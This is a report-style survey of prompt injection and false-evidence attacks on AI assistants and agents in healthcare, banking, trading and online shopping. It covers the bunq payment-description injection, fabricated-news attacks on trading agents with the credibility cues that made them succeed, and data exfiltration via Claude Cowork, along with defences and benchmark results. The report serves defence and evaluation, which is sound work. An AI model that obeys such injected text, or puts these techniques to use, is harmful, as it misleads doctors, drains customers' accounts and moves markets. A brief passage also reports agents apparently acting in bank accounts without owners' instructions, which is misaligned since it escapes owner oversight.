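Mindgard did not request any medicine or interfere with real consultations, so its test doesn't show that a doctor would have approved the dose. Mindgard also acknowledged that US doctors can't prescribe OxyContin without seeing the patient in person. It was concerned that the same method could give a doctor false guidance about other medicines.

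Mindgard contacted Doctronic on 23 January and sent the details that day. Doctronic closed the support request two days later. Mindgard replied that the problem remained and that it intended to publish, and Doctronic closed the request again. Mindgard published its findings on 3 March.

### Doctronic's reply

MedCity News' *The Saga of Utah’s Rx Refill Bot* (2026) gives the company's response. Doctronic's co-chief executive Matt Pavelle said that Mindgard had made a chatbot produce unsafe text, which is a known weakness of LLMs, but that this text could not authorise a prescription. The Utah renewal system, he said, works differently:

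- It takes the medicine from the patient's records and can renew only what a clinician has already prescribed.
- It covers a fixed list of 190 medicines and excludes controlled substances such as OxyContin.
- It can't change a dose, and it checks doses against outside databases.
- It passes unusual cases to a doctor.

This is a strong argument against the claim that a patient could talk the renewal system into tripling an opioid dose, because nothing the chatbot writes can change the drug list or the dose if ordinary software enforces them. But Mindgard had no access to the renewal system, and its founder, Peter Garraghan, said the company could neither prove nor disprove that a separate version existed. The public evidence for these limits therefore consists of statements by Doctronic and the state.

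The reply is weaker on the visit note, which is part of Doctronic's nationwide service. Pavelle told Axios that a licensed doctor reviews every prescription on that service before authorising it. This review is a safeguard, but the false note is meant to influence the doctor who carries it out.

### The medical board objects

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately, pending further discussion, in a letter of 20 April signed by 11 of its 14 members. They objected that they had learned of the pilot only after it was running, and that every renewal requires clinical judgement about doses, side effects and interactions with other medicines. The letter does not mention Mindgard or security, so it isn't evidence that the board thought attackers could manipulate the system.

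The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) says the pilot was still in its first phase, in which a doctor approves every renewal before it goes to a pharmacy. In the second phase, a doctor would review each renewal soon after the system issued it. In the third, doctors would check only a random sample. The system has to perform safely in each phase before moving to the next, and the state can change or cancel the pilot at any time.

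Human review would therefore protect least against an attack in the third phase. A random sample can reveal a common error, but it would probably miss a few manipulated renewals among thousands. If doctors checked 5% of renewals, for example, they would have about a 14% chance of seeing at least one of three manipulated ones. In that phase, protection would depend mostly on the limits that Pavelle described.

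In June, the American College of Physicians (2026) urged Utah's medical board to press for strong safeguards and continued oversight by doctors. In July, Constantin (2026) reported in *Utah's AI prescription pilot alarms its medical board* that the board wanted the pilot halted.

### Several models reading the same false note

Researchers have built medical systems in which several models discuss a case before deciding. *The Model Knows Better* (Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner, 2026) tested two such systems in October 2026 to see whether a group would catch an injection that fools one member. In MedAgents, a panel of specialist agents discusses each case until its members agree. MDAgents uses one agent for simple cases and teams for complex ones.

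The main test used 591 questions from US medical licensing exams. The researchers added one passage to each patient's record, arguing for a randomly chosen wrong answer. Of the eight kinds of passage, two gave the model instructions and six used persuasion. An attack succeeded if it changed a correct answer to the chosen wrong one.

| System | No defence | Best existing defence | New method |
|---|---|---|---|
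| One Qwen model | 28.7% | 14.3% | 4.1% |
| MDAgents with Qwen | 26.8% | 15.0% | 3.7% |
| MedAgents with Qwen | 21.7% | 9.9% | 4.2% |
| One Llama model | 52.2% | 17.7% | 5.6% |
| MDAgents with Llama | 60.9% | 23.9% | 7.4% |

Putting agents in a group helped a little with Qwen but made results worse with Llama. A group corrects errors when its members make different ones, but here every agent read the same false passage. In MDAgents with Llama, most members of a team agreed on a wrong answer in about a fifth of cases without an attack and in almost two thirds with one.

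The existing defences worked best against passages that gave instructions and were much less effective against notes reporting that a team of specialists had agreed on the wrong answer. In one case, such a note led MDAgents to recommend reassurance instead of a preventive drug for a newborn exposed to HIV. Even with the best existing defence, these notes succeeded against MDAgents in 31% of cases with Qwen and 44% with Llama. Sakib and colleagues classify the notes as prompt injection, but they are false evidence and contain no command for a filter to find.

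### Checking judgements against findings

The models could usually recognise the false passage when they considered it separately. Sakib and colleagues took cases in which a system had followed the passage and asked the same model whether the patient's findings supported it. The model rejected the passage in 84% to 89% of them. The researchers based their defence on this result. After the system has made its first decision, the defence works as follows:

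1. A small model sorts the sentences in the record into findings, such as symptoms and test results, and judgements, such as diagnoses and recommendations.
2. A second model checks whether any of the judgements supports the system's decision or rules out an alternative. If none does, the decision stands.
3. Otherwise, a model compares each judgement with the findings and with its own medical knowledge. It doesn't see the system's decision.
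4. The software removes the judgements that fail, and the system decides again.

In the case of the newborn, a judgement that the baby was at high risk passed the software's check because a finding in the record supported it. The false specialist note failed, and after the software removed it, MDAgents recommended the drug again.

The first step prevents the false note from being used as evidence for itself. When the researchers skipped it, the fake expert note succeeded in 33% to 40% of cases, compared with 10% under the full method. The defence changed accuracy on unaltered questions by less than half a percentage point and cost about $2 per 1,000 records.

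The defence was less effective against an adaptive attacker who could see the answer and rewrite the passage up to five times. These attacks succeeded in 27% to 35% of cases, down from 54% to 84% without it. On MPIB's indirect attacks, the defence only reduced MDAgents' share of harmful answers with Qwen from 26.5% to 14.1%.

The defence can also remove good advice. Adding a true expert note to the exam questions raised the accuracy of MDAgents with Qwen from 89% to 98%, but the defence lowered it to 93%. On a harder set of questions, a true note raised accuracy from 37% to 83%, and the defence cut it to 52%. The checking model keeps only the specialist opinions it can confirm, so the defence loses the most information in difficult cases, where specialist opinions are most useful.

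It does not cover false findings. The software would probably treat a forged test result as a finding and use it to judge everything else. Sakib and colleagues also used exam questions and published test cases, which are shorter and tidier than real patients' records.

### Attacks and ordinary errors

Models also give harmful advice when nobody attacks them. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) measured this with 100 cases based on questions that doctors had sent to specialists at Stanford. Specialists and other doctors rated 4,249 possible actions, such as ordering a test or starting a drug, by how much good or harm each would do. The study has since been updated with models from 2026 and now covers 20 recent models and four specialised clinical tools. Following their advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system, compared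 with 37% for doing nothing.

More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, such as failing to recommend an important test. The systems also did worse when the researchers added details that should not have affected the advice. These are potential harms judged from text, and the scoring was strict about advice that an answer implied but didn't state.

NOHARM's rates cannot be compared directly with attack success rates, because the cases and the definitions of failure differ. The exam questions allow a fairer comparison, because the same systems answered them with and without an attack. MDAgents with Llama got 18.6% of the questions wrong without an attack. On average, an attack changed its answers from right to wrong on a further 50% of all the questions (60.9% of the 81.4% it had answered correctly). With Qwen, the system got 10.7% wrong without an attack, and an attack changed a further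 24% from right to wrong.

An attack therefore greatly increases the risk in the conversation it targets, but ordinary errors can occur in any conversation. Suppose a system makes severe errors in 2.9% of cases, the lowest rate in NOHARM, and attacks on it succeed 61% of the time, the highest rate for the cooperating models. Attackers would have to target about one case in 20 to cause as many errors as the system makes without them. This estimate is rough because the two rates come from different tests, but ordinary errors are probably the larger risk for most patients.

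Averages say less about a patient whom someone has a reason to target, because an attacker can choose the victim and the drug.

None of these studies or reports identifies a patient harmed by such an attack. The researchers used simulated conversations, exam questions, anonymised images or their own accounts. Mindgard mentions the closest case, a Californian teenager who died after asking ChatGPT how to combine prescription and recreational drugs. Mindgard describes no outside attacker and doesn't say whether he had bypassed the model's safety rules.

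As with altered scans, a successful attack could be hard to recognise afterwards. Claude 3.5 Sonnet missed 17% of the cancers in Clusmann and colleagues' images even without a prompt injection, so a hospital that found a missed tumour would have little reason to look for a hidden instruction.

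## AI agents gain access to money, 2025 to 2026

Anyone who sends money to a bank customer can usually add a short description to the payment. If the bank's assistant reads those descriptions, a stranger can use one for an indirect prompt injection. *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant* (Vissers and Van hamme, 2026) describes such an attack on the assistant of bunq, a Dutch digital bank with more than 20 million customers.

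### The €0.02 transfer

The attack had four steps:

1. The attacker sent the customer €0.02 and put the injection in the description.
2. The customer opened the bank's app and asked the assistant to show recent transactions.
3. The assistant's software fetched the transactions, including the attacker's, and passed them to the LLM with their descriptions.
4. The LLM followed the injection and showed the customer a fake request to log in again.

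The attack relied on the customer to respond to the request, so the assistant didn't need permission to move money. The message appeared in the bank's own app and could refer to the customer's real payments, which an ordinary phishing email from outside the bank rarely mentions.

bunq already had software that looked for injections. It missed this one because the description resembled ordinary transaction data and lacked the usual warning signs, such as an order to ignore earlier instructions. The remedies that Vissers and Van hamme discussed with the bank included showing the model fewer descriptions, restricting links in its answers and monitoring it for unusual behaviour. They say that they and bunq then confirmed that the bank's changes had fixed the flaw.

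Vissers and Van hamme work for Blue41, the security company that did the test, so their report isn't independent. It describes a controlled demonstration, not an attack on a real customer. A criminal would need customers' account numbers, and each transfer would identify the sender's account. But sending €0.02 to 10,000 customers would cost only €200.

### How a trading agent places an order

A trading agent buys and sells shares for its owner. In 2026 the US broker Robinhood began letting customers connect outside agents to their accounts, and other brokers introduced similar services. Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, write that Robinhood had reported more than 150,000 agent accounts by September.

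A simple trading agent works like this:

1. Software collects recent share prices and calculates indicators from them, such as the average over the past 20 days.
2. It adds headlines and social media posts about the company, the owner's current holdings and the money available.
3. An LLM reads all this along with a trading policy, such as following price trends, and writes an order in a fixed format.
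4. Ordinary software sends the order to the broker.

The agent is in effect a function π(*m*, *x*) = (*a*, *q*, *t*, *s*) that takes market data *m* and text *x*. It returns an action *a* (buy, sell or hold), a number of shares *q*, a price *t* at which to take a profit, and a price *s* at which to sell and limit a loss. Someone who can only post online can change *x* but nothing else.

### Fabricated news

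In *Fake News, Real Crashes*, published in October, Wang and Saxena (2026) tested how much control this gives an attacker. They ran about 10,000 decisions on 15 US stocks, using historical prices and no real money. Their main agent used GPT-4o mini, an older, cheap OpenAI model. They argue that ordinary investors would choose a model like this because slower ones cost more and may react too late to the news.

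An attack counted as successful if it changed the action or the number of shares. The researchers repeated each decision ten times without an attack. None of the 150 repeats differed from the original, so random variation doesn't explain the results.

| What the attacker added | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| A fabricated event, such as an executive's arrest | 79.1% |
| Fake technical indicators | 64.8% |
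| The same false conclusion from several supposed sources | 61.6% |
| A few selected indicators, with an instruction to use only those | 52.5% |
| A claim that opinion about the stock had changed | 50.7% |
| All fabricated information | 61.7% |
| All injected instructions | 13.8% |

Most of the fabricated information was false evidence, though the attacks with selected indicators also included an instruction. The model's trading policy was to act on news, so a false report worked without making the model break any rule, while an order to ignore the policy conflicted with its task.

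The 14% rate for injected instructions is weaker evidence of security than it looks. The researchers wrote both kinds of attack in advance and did not adapt them to the agent. Adapted attacks succeeded far more often in CAISI's hijacking tests. Some of the injections also tried to manipulate tools, which this agent didn't have. Excluding those injections, the rate was 16.2%.

Two fabricated posts of about 30 words worked on every stock in every repetition. One reported the chief executive's arrest, and the other said the finance chief had resigned after admitting to inflated revenue. Adding as many as 240 other headlines didn't weaken the attack on the three stocks tested, but none of those headlines contradicted the false claim.

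A separate test used 22 kinds of event. Rumours about regulators or legal cases changed the agent's decision 67% of the time, compared with 26% for vague claims about market mood. When an attack changed the decision, the agent took the action the attacker wanted in 87% of cases.

### Credibility cues

Wang and Saxena then reworded the posts to find out which features made them succeed. Removing either the source, such as "federal investigators", or the signs of urgency, such as "BREAKING", cut the success rate of the arrest story from 100% to 0%, even though the claim stayed the same.

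This result comes from one stock per template and five repetitions, so it may not apply to other stocks or stories. A careful investor would also give less weight to a report without a source. The agent's weakness was accepting a source that anyone could have invented. A filter that blocked posts with these cues would also block real breaking news, which uses the same language.

Fake indicators also succeeded far more often when the agent would otherwise have held (91%) than when it was about to buy (12%). Average success ranged from 34% for Microsoft to 87% for Amazon. A more cautious trading policy reduced the success rate across five stocks from 70% to 28%, but gave no protection on two of them.

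### Larger models

The researchers tried five of their strongest attacks on two larger models, again on five stocks.

| Attack | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated event | 100% | 93% | 43% |
| Claim about opinion | 53% | 33% | 40% |
| Fake indicators | 20% | 0% | 60% |
| Several supposed sources | 53% | 0% | 40% |
| Average | 65% | 44% | 45% |

GPT-5 resisted fabricated events much better than GPT-4o and fake indicators much worse. Wang and Saxena conclude that GPT-5 is no better protected, which is true on average. The average counts fabricated events twice, because two of the five attacks were of that kind. It would be risky to predict from so few attacks and stocks how the models that have replaced GPT-5 would behave.

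In most tests, the researchers had labelled the fake item as adversarial, and this also affected the results. In a test on three stocks, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ignored every labelled item but changed its decision 46% of the time when the same items appeared as ordinary headlines. Without the label, three models from OpenAI and Google changed their decisions 60% to 72% of the time. Labelling the attack in a test can therefore make a model look much safer than it would be in use.

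### Groups of trading agents

Some trading systems divide the work among several agents. Wang and Saxena tested three arrangements on eight stocks:

- In a chain, a news analyst passes a report to a risk evaluator, who passes an assessment to the trader.
- In a star, three analysts separately assess the company's finances, its share price and public opinion. Another agent combines their reports for the trader.
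- In a debate, three analysts exchange views over two rounds, and the trader reads the whole discussion.

| Arrangement | Success rate, compared with the single agent's normal decision | Success rate, compared with the group's own normal decision |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 75% | 75% |
| Chain | 28.5% | 31% |
| Star | 9% | 9.5% |
| Debate | 74.5% | 83.5% |

Debate gave no protection because the analysts repeated the false story to one another until it looked like a consensus. The medical groups that Sakib and colleagues tested had a similar problem, since every agent read the same false passage. In the star arrangement, the false story still reached the analysts, but the trader received a more cautious summary, which may have helped partly by removing the credibility cues that the single agent had responded to.

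The star arrangement looks like a good defence, but a group that ignores a fake report of an arrest may also ignore a real one, because the two would read alike. When there was no attack, the star traded as often as the single agent. However, only one stock in eight prompted a trade in that test, so it provides little evidence of how the group would respond to important news that was true.

### $16,000 out of $20,000

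To estimate the financial effect, Wang and Saxena ran the single agent day by day over two months of past prices for six stocks. It had $10,000 of its owner's money and could borrow another $10,000. Each false buy signal led it to commit about $16,000, 80% of the total.

The attacker controlled the agent's trades, but whether the owner gained or lost depended on the market. One false post changed the account's final value very little on average. Repeated false signals to buy left the account about $1,309 better off than it would have been without them, mainly because one stock rose sharply. Repeated false reports of an arrest left it $309 worse off. To profit, the attacker would also need money to trade against the agent.

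The attack exposed account owners to a risk they hadn't chosen, even if they ended up with a gain. During the false buying campaign, the account's largest fall from its peak value was on average 7.9 percentage points deeper than without the attack.

### Attacks inside the trading system

*TradeTrap* (Yan, Mei and colleagues, 2025) assumed an attacker with more access. According to Wang and Saxena, it tampered with four parts of the agents' systems: market information, strategy, the record of holdings and order placement. It ran the agents on historical prices, so one day's mistake could affect the next day's decision. If an attacker erased a purchase from the record, for example, an agent might keep buying shares it already owned. Someone who had broken into the operator's computers might be able to do this, but not an outsider who can only post false news.

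In another 2026 study, Rizvani, Apruzzese and Laskov showed that attackers can make hidden changes to real headlines by replacing letters with lookalikes from other alphabets and adding text that people can't see. One day of altered headlines lowered a simulated trading system's annual return by up to 17.7 percentage points.

Wang and Saxena had earlier reviewed 15 academic trading schemes for controls that would limit such damage. None described a way to stop trading without waiting for the LLM, and none checked both where a report came from and whether other sources agreed. Seven schemes had public code, and none of it enforced a loss limit or a maximum holding outside the model.

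These findings apply to published designs, and a commercial broker may have added its own limits. None of the seven code releases could place a real order as published. But people building products may copy these designs, and the most popular has more than 100,000 stars, or bookmarks, on GitHub. Some ratings required judgement, and when Wang and Saxena had an LLM rate the schemes separately, its ratings differed from theirs 53% of the time.

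### Could a fake headline crash a market?

In 2013, hackers used the Associated Press' Twitter account to falsely report explosions at the White House, and US shares briefly lost $136 billion in value. Wang and Saxena worry that trading agents could react to fake news faster and more uniformly than people, since many agents read the same news and use the same few models.

*Fake News, Real Crashes* measures one agent at a time against past prices, which don't change when the agent trades. Despite its title, it therefore doesn't directly test whether agents' trades could cause a crash. If 1,000 agents each committed $16,000, they would place $16 million in orders, which could move the price of a rarely traded stock but would be small next to a normal day's trading in Apple or Microsoft.

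Wang and Saxena found that three AI models from 2026 each sold an entire holding after one fake headline. They then put hundreds of agents that made the same decisions into a simulated market. With 400 agents, the headline caused a crash in every run. In another test, with no attacker, 400 agents that sold when prices fell deepened a crash from 9.2% to 17.3%.

The main crash in the simulation depends on every agent selling everything in a single order, with all the orders arriving almost together. Real owners hold different stocks, choose different policies and run their agents at different times. The effect also depends on how much the agents trade compared with everyone else, so the figure of 400 agents means little by itself. The simulation gives good reason to think that similar agents could worsen a fall in price, but it can't be used to predict how many agents it would take in a real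 market.

It also suggests automatic halts and strict loss limits, both enforced outside the LLM. These prevented the headline crash and the extra fall in the other test. The trading pause that US exchanges use for large stocks never started in 300 runs with the fake headline.

### How a shopping agent pays

When people shop online, they normally see the seller and the price before they click "buy", and the bank can treat the payment as approved. With a shopping agent, the customer may approve only a general request, such as running shoes for up to €100, and the agent later chooses the shoes, the shop and the price. The Consumer Bankers Association, a US trade group, considers the lack of approval at the point of sale a key difference from ordinary electronic payments.

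An agent that has the customer's card details can type them into the shop's website like any other buyer. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) notes that the bank may see what the agent spent but not what the customer authorised. A safer system could give the agent a payment code that works once, for up to €100. Ordinary software would enforce the limit even if an attacker misled the agent. But a €95 payment to a fake shop would still go through, so the limit reduces the loss but doesn't detect the fraud.

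The companies designing these systems have not settled how approval should work. Consumer Reports' *Takeaways from “The Race to Standardize Agentic Commerce” Webinar* describes a discussion with Stripe, Visa and the payment company Skyfire about identity, consent, loyalty and accountability when no person clicks the button to buy. Loyalty matters because an agent could serve the shop or its own developer at the customer's expense.

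According to Wang and Saxena, a 2026 review of agentic commerce by Mao and colleagues covers attacks on payment, negotiation and markets. Hidden text on a product page might send an AI agent to a fake checkout. A seller negotiating with an agent might trick it into revealing the most its owner would pay. Someone might also manipulate a market by using false reviews or prices to influence many agents at once.

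Agents that set prices for sellers can also be vulnerable. In 2026, Dohun Lee and Hyunwoo Park found that changing the format of numbers, the order of competitors or the accompanying commentary could change the price an agent set. The underlying figures stayed the same, so checking them for errors would not have revealed the manipulation.

In September 2026 NatWest, Bank of America, ING, Capital One, ASB Bank and Commonwealth Bank of Australia warned that shopping agents could increase scams, fraud and leaks of personal data, according to Reuters' *Int'l banks warn AI shopping bots raise scam, fraud and data-privacy risks* (2026). The banks were concerned about agents entering card details directly into websites and steering customers to payment methods with weaker protection. They also said the technology was moving faster than consumer protections.

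The banks proposed that agents disclose when they are involved in a purchase and that developers explain more clearly how agents make decisions. They also wanted customers and shops to be free to choose their AI shopping services. Pizzolato (2026), in *Are banks falling behind on agentic commerce standards?*, points out that other payment companies were already going ahead with the technology.

Reuters reports that AI agents' share of searches at the British retailer John Lewis had reached 2.5%, up from 0.3% a year earlier. The figure covers searches rather than purchases, so neither it nor the warning shows that agents were already making many purchases. But retailers were already competing to influence chatbots' recommendations, as the businesses in Microsoft's study had done by planting text in assistants' memories.

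### Personal agents inside bank accounts

Some customers have given their agents the password to their bank account. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* on 22 October that large US banks had found outside agents operating in customers' accounts. The customers had generally given permission, but most banks require customers to log in themselves. "Unauthorised" access therefore usually meant access the bank had not agreed to, rather than a break-in.

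Unnamed sources said some agents had also contacted call centres or appeared to act without instructions from their owners. They said many banks couldn't tell whether a customer had requested an agent's actions, so an agent that appeared to act alone might have been following an instruction the bank couldn't see. A Morgan Stanley spokesperson said the bank had not observed "rogue AI agents accessing our platforms", which doesn't rule out agents using passwords customers had given them.

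The largest banks had already started restricting AI agents. PYMNTS's *Jamie Dimon Slams the Door on Rogue AI Agents* (2026) reported on 14 October that JPMorgan Chase would not let outside agents move money or pay bills. According to Albu's *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* (2026), Citi did not allow outside agents to log in or make transactions, but customers could still share account information with certain approved services. Albu also reports that Bank of America wanted a person to approve money leaving an account. According to Mills, Morgan Stanley had also begun blocking outside agents.

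PYMNTS reports in *Big Banks Won't Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (2026) that the common position is to let agents see accounts but not move money on their own. Some smaller US banks allow what JPMorgan restricts, according to Yang's *How Smaller Banks Are Giving Agents Access to Accounts*.

### The banks' case and the customers' case

The banks mainly argue that they can't reliably distinguish a customer's agent from a thief's software, since both log in with the right password. Their fraud filters were trained on payments made by people, and an agent may behave differently from its owner. An attacker who misleads an agent doesn't need to steal the password, because the agent already has it. Read-only access prevents a misled agent from making payments, but the agent could still leak account information if it can send data out.

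Who pays for agents' mistakes is also unresolved. The Consumer Bankers Association says in a white paper that US limits on customers' losses may not apply if they gave an agent their payment details. *Major Banks Warn Customers Could Be Liable For AI Mistakes* (Michelle, 2026) reports that banks have begun telling customers this.

The case for letting customers use agents is that the money is theirs, and many people already let an accountant or relative help manage it. An agent could pay bills on time for someone who finds online banking difficult, or move savings to an account with a better interest rate. Banks have another reason to object to agents moving savings, since Albu reports that US lenders have told regulators that agents could move idle deposits into products that pay more. A bank that blocks agents may be protecting its own profits from competition as well as preventing fraud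 against its customers.

Bank of America was one of the six banks that had called for customers to be free to choose their AI shopping services. Its restriction a few weeks later doesn't directly contradict that position, because an agent could choose a product and leave the payment to the customer. But the freedom to choose an agent is much less useful if the agent always has to stop before paying.

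Banks already give budgeting apps such as Quicken read-only access to accounts, and they could do the same for agents so that customers wouldn't have to share passwords. For payments, a bank could let the agent prepare a transfer but require the customer to check the recipient and amount and approve it in the bank's own app, where the agent couldn't change the details or give the approval. This would stop the agent from paying without permission, but a customer misled by the same false information as the agent would still approve the payment.

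Completely blocking agents could also backfire if customers hid them better. CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts* reports that customers were already sharing passwords with agents against their banks' terms. An official connection would at least let the bank identify the agent, restrict its permissions and cut off its access without locking out the customer. Several bank executives told Mills that they needed a middle ground, but that being very permissive was too risky for now. Lawyers quoted in Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* expect the dispute to test consumer protection law and possibly lead to lawsuits.

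## Attempts to stop prompt injection, 2023 to 2026

Banks that stop outside agents from moving money limit the damage a misled agent can do. Developers also try to make agents harder to mislead by training models to ignore instructions in the material they read and by filtering that material. Most large developers now combine these methods, because each fails against some attacks and makes the agent less useful in some way.

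### Training the model

Anthropic trains its Claude models with reinforcement learning on simulated web pages that contain injections. The model earns a reward when it recognises an injection and refuses to follow it, even if the text sounds official or urgent. Google DeepMind attacks its own Gemini models with methods that adapt to the model's responses (Shi, Lin and colleagues, *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, 2025). Google says that training on adversarial data made Gemini 2.5 significantly more resistant.

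Microsoft also uses spotlighting, which sets untrusted text apart from the rest of the input, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*. For example, the software might put an unusual character between all the words of a web page and instruct the model not to follow commands in text written that way. This makes the boundary clearer, but the model can still follow those commands.

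Training a model on more prompt injection attacks doesn't always make it safer. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) describes research in which this training made agents easier to hijack. Thousands of recorded attacks may be variations on a single one, and a model trained on them may learn little about other attacks.

Ignoring instructions in documents makes a model less useful, because users want many of them followed. A patient might ask an assistant to read a hospital's letter about preparing for surgery and add the steps to a calendar. A model that ignored every instruction in a document couldn't do this, so training has to teach it which instructions serve the user's request. This takes judgement, and the model will sometimes follow instructions it should ignore or ignore ones the user wants followed.

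### Filters

A filter is a separate program, usually a smaller model, that checks text before the main model acts on it. Anthropic's filters look for commands in hidden text, altered images and deceptive buttons, and change Claude's behaviour when they find one.

Better safeguards can reduce successful prompt injections more than a better model can. In November 2025, Anthropic tested its browser extension with an automated attacker that combined known techniques and had 100 attempts in each test environment. Without safeguards, 8.0% of attacks succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5, its newest model at the time. The company's original safeguards reduced this only to 7.6%, but improved ones reduced it to 1.4%. With the improved safeguards, the older Sonnet 4 had a rate of 2.0%, lower than that of Opus 4.5 without them.

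Filters also flag harmless text. Suppose a hospital's assistant reads 100,000 documents a month and ten of them contain injections. A filter that catches nine of the ten but also flags 0.5% of the harmless documents will wrongly flag about 500 a month. If the software withholds these, the assistant may miss a test result. If staff check them, the hospital loses some of the time the assistant was meant to save.

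Some products also filter the agent's actions. In Anthropic's "auto mode", one program looks for injections in what the agent reads, and another blocks potentially dangerous actions. If each stopped 90% of attacks and their failures were unrelated, only 1% of attacks would get past both. But their failures may well be related, because an injection that looks like a routine business request could get past the first program and lead to an action that looks routine enough to get past the second. The EchoLeak email got past four different protections in Microsoft's Copilot.

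### Designs that limit a misled model

Training and filters reduce the chance that an injection works. A third approach is to restrict what the model can do if one succeeds.

In April 2023 Willison proposed dividing an assistant between two models, one with access to tools and one that reads untrusted text. Edoardo Debenedetti and others developed the idea further in CaMeL, a design they published in 2025. Suppose a user asks an assistant to pay a plumber's latest invoice, which arrived by email:

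1. A planning model sees only the user's request. It writes a short program to find the plumber's latest email, extract the amount and account number, and make the payment.
2. Ordinary software runs the program and fetches the email.
3. A second model, which has no tools, reads the email and returns the amount and account number.
4. The software records that both values came from an email. Before paying, it checks them against fixed rules, such as one that allows payments only to saved accounts unless the user confirms a new one.

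If the email contains a hidden instruction to forward the whole inbox, the inbox is not forwarded, because the planning model never sees the instruction and the second model can't send anything. An injection could still make the second model return the wrong account number, so the rules in the last step are necessary.

CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks in a standard test of agents, compared with 84% for a system without the defence. It works poorly for tasks where the plan depends on what the agent reads, such as doing what a landlord's email asks, and it needs someone to write the rules. Microsoft has developed a related design called FIDES. According to PYMNTS, it tracks the flow of information to block indirect injections by fixed rules instead of a model's judgement.

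A simpler defense is to limit what the assistant is permitted to do. Heaton (2026) argues in *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* that permissions almost entirely determine how serious an injection is. An assistant that can only read a document and write a summary can do little harm, but it also can't book an appointment or pay a bill.

A permission can also allow more than it appears to. VentureBeat describes an attack on Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office tasks. The agent could send data only to approved addresses, but these included Anthropic's own service. The security company PromptArmor hid an injection in a file and got the agent to send confidential documents out through that service.

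Requiring human confirmation before sensitive actions lets an agent keep broader permissions, but it takes the user's time and works only if the user reads each request carefully.

None of these methods protects against false evidence. In the plumber example, a forged invoice from a hijacked account would produce a normal-looking plan, and the user might well confirm the new account number. A separate defence is to check claims against other evidence, as Sakib and colleagues did with patients' records.

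### One attempt and a hundred attempts

Developers publish test results for new models in documents called system cards. Anthropic's card for Opus 4.5 includes results from the Agent Red Teaming (ART) benchmark, made by the security company Gray Swan. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, a single strong attack succeeded 4.7% of the time, but the rate rose to 33.6% with ten attempts and 63% with 100. Opus 4.5 still did better than rivals such as Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1, which had rates as high as 92%.

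The table compares these rates with those expected if each attempt independently had a 4.7% chance of success. The last column shows the expected rates if instead 37% of the test cases can't be broken and each attempt on the others has a 7.5% chance of success.

| Attempts | Reported | Independent attempts, same chance in every case | 37% of cases unbreakable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% | 4.7% |
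| 10 | 33.6% | 38% | 34% |
| 100 | 63% | 99% | 63% |

The gap between 63% and 99% suggests that some cases were much harder to break than others, as in CAISI's hijacking tests. The last column fits the results well, but so would other assumptions. For example, the remaining cases might be very hard rather than impossible to break, in which case thousands of attempts could break more of them.

The success of prompt injection depends on the kind of task as much as on the number of attempts. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment without added safeguards. When the same model operated a computer through its screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. At least one of 200 attempts succeeded 78.6% of the time without safeguards and 57.1% of the time with them.

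### Opus 5 and a new benchmark

By 2026 the ART benchmark had become too easy to be useful. hugobowne's summary *Prompt Injection Robustness* reports an attack success rate of 0.1% for one attempt and near zero for 100 attempts against Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from April 2026. Anthropic stopped reporting ART results and switched to the Indirect Prompt Injection (IPI) benchmark, which Gray Swan built with British and US government institutes and several developers.

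On IPI, attacks on Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, succeeded 0.2% of the time with one attempt and 2.0% within 15. The 2.0% is not directly comparable with the 63% from eight months earlier, which allowed 100 attempts and came from a benchmark with different tasks and attacks. IPI has 28 new scenarios, including some in which the agent operates a computer through its screen. Its 1,130 attacks come from a competition like the one Dziemian and colleagues ran. They were selected because they worked on several models, and none was designed specifically for Opus 5.

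Comparisons within IPI are safer. The table shows how often an attacker succeeded within 15 attempts, according to Anthropic.

| Model | Developer | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 5.5% |
| Muse Spark | Meta | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | OpenAI | 43.9% |

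Anthropic published this comparison, in which its own Claude models performed best. It tested them without added safeguards, while the other companies' models may have had some, so the test conditions don't obviously favour Claude. Anthropic warns against comparing Gemini 3.1 Pro with the others, because participants in the competition that supplied the attacks had targeted it directly.

### Attackers who adapt

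Anthropic also uses tests in which the attacker learns from earlier attempts. The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded and, in brackets, the number of scenarios broken at least once. The models wrote out their reasoning before acting. The attacker had 200 attempts at each coding and computer-use scenario and ten at each browser scenario.

| Task | Opus 4.8, no safeguards | Opus 5, no safeguards | Opus 5, with safeguards |
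|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 7.03% (23 of 40) | 0.56% (13 of 40) | 0.18% (4 of 40) |
| Operating a computer | 7.14% (7 of 14) | 0.54% (1 of 14) | 0.25% (1 of 14) |
| Browsing | 31.5% (81 of 129) | 3.70% (11 of 129) | 0% (0 of 129) |

Opus 5 was a large improvement on all three tasks. But in coding, where only 0.56% of attacks succeeded, a persistent attacker still eventually got through in about a third of the scenarios. The attacker in that test had practised on earlier models, so an attacker that had practised on Opus 5 might have done better.

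Relying on one benchmark can also be misleading. Mythos 5 was nearly as resistant as Opus 5 on IPI, but it failed in 71 of the 129 browser scenarios without safeguards and in none with auto mode on.

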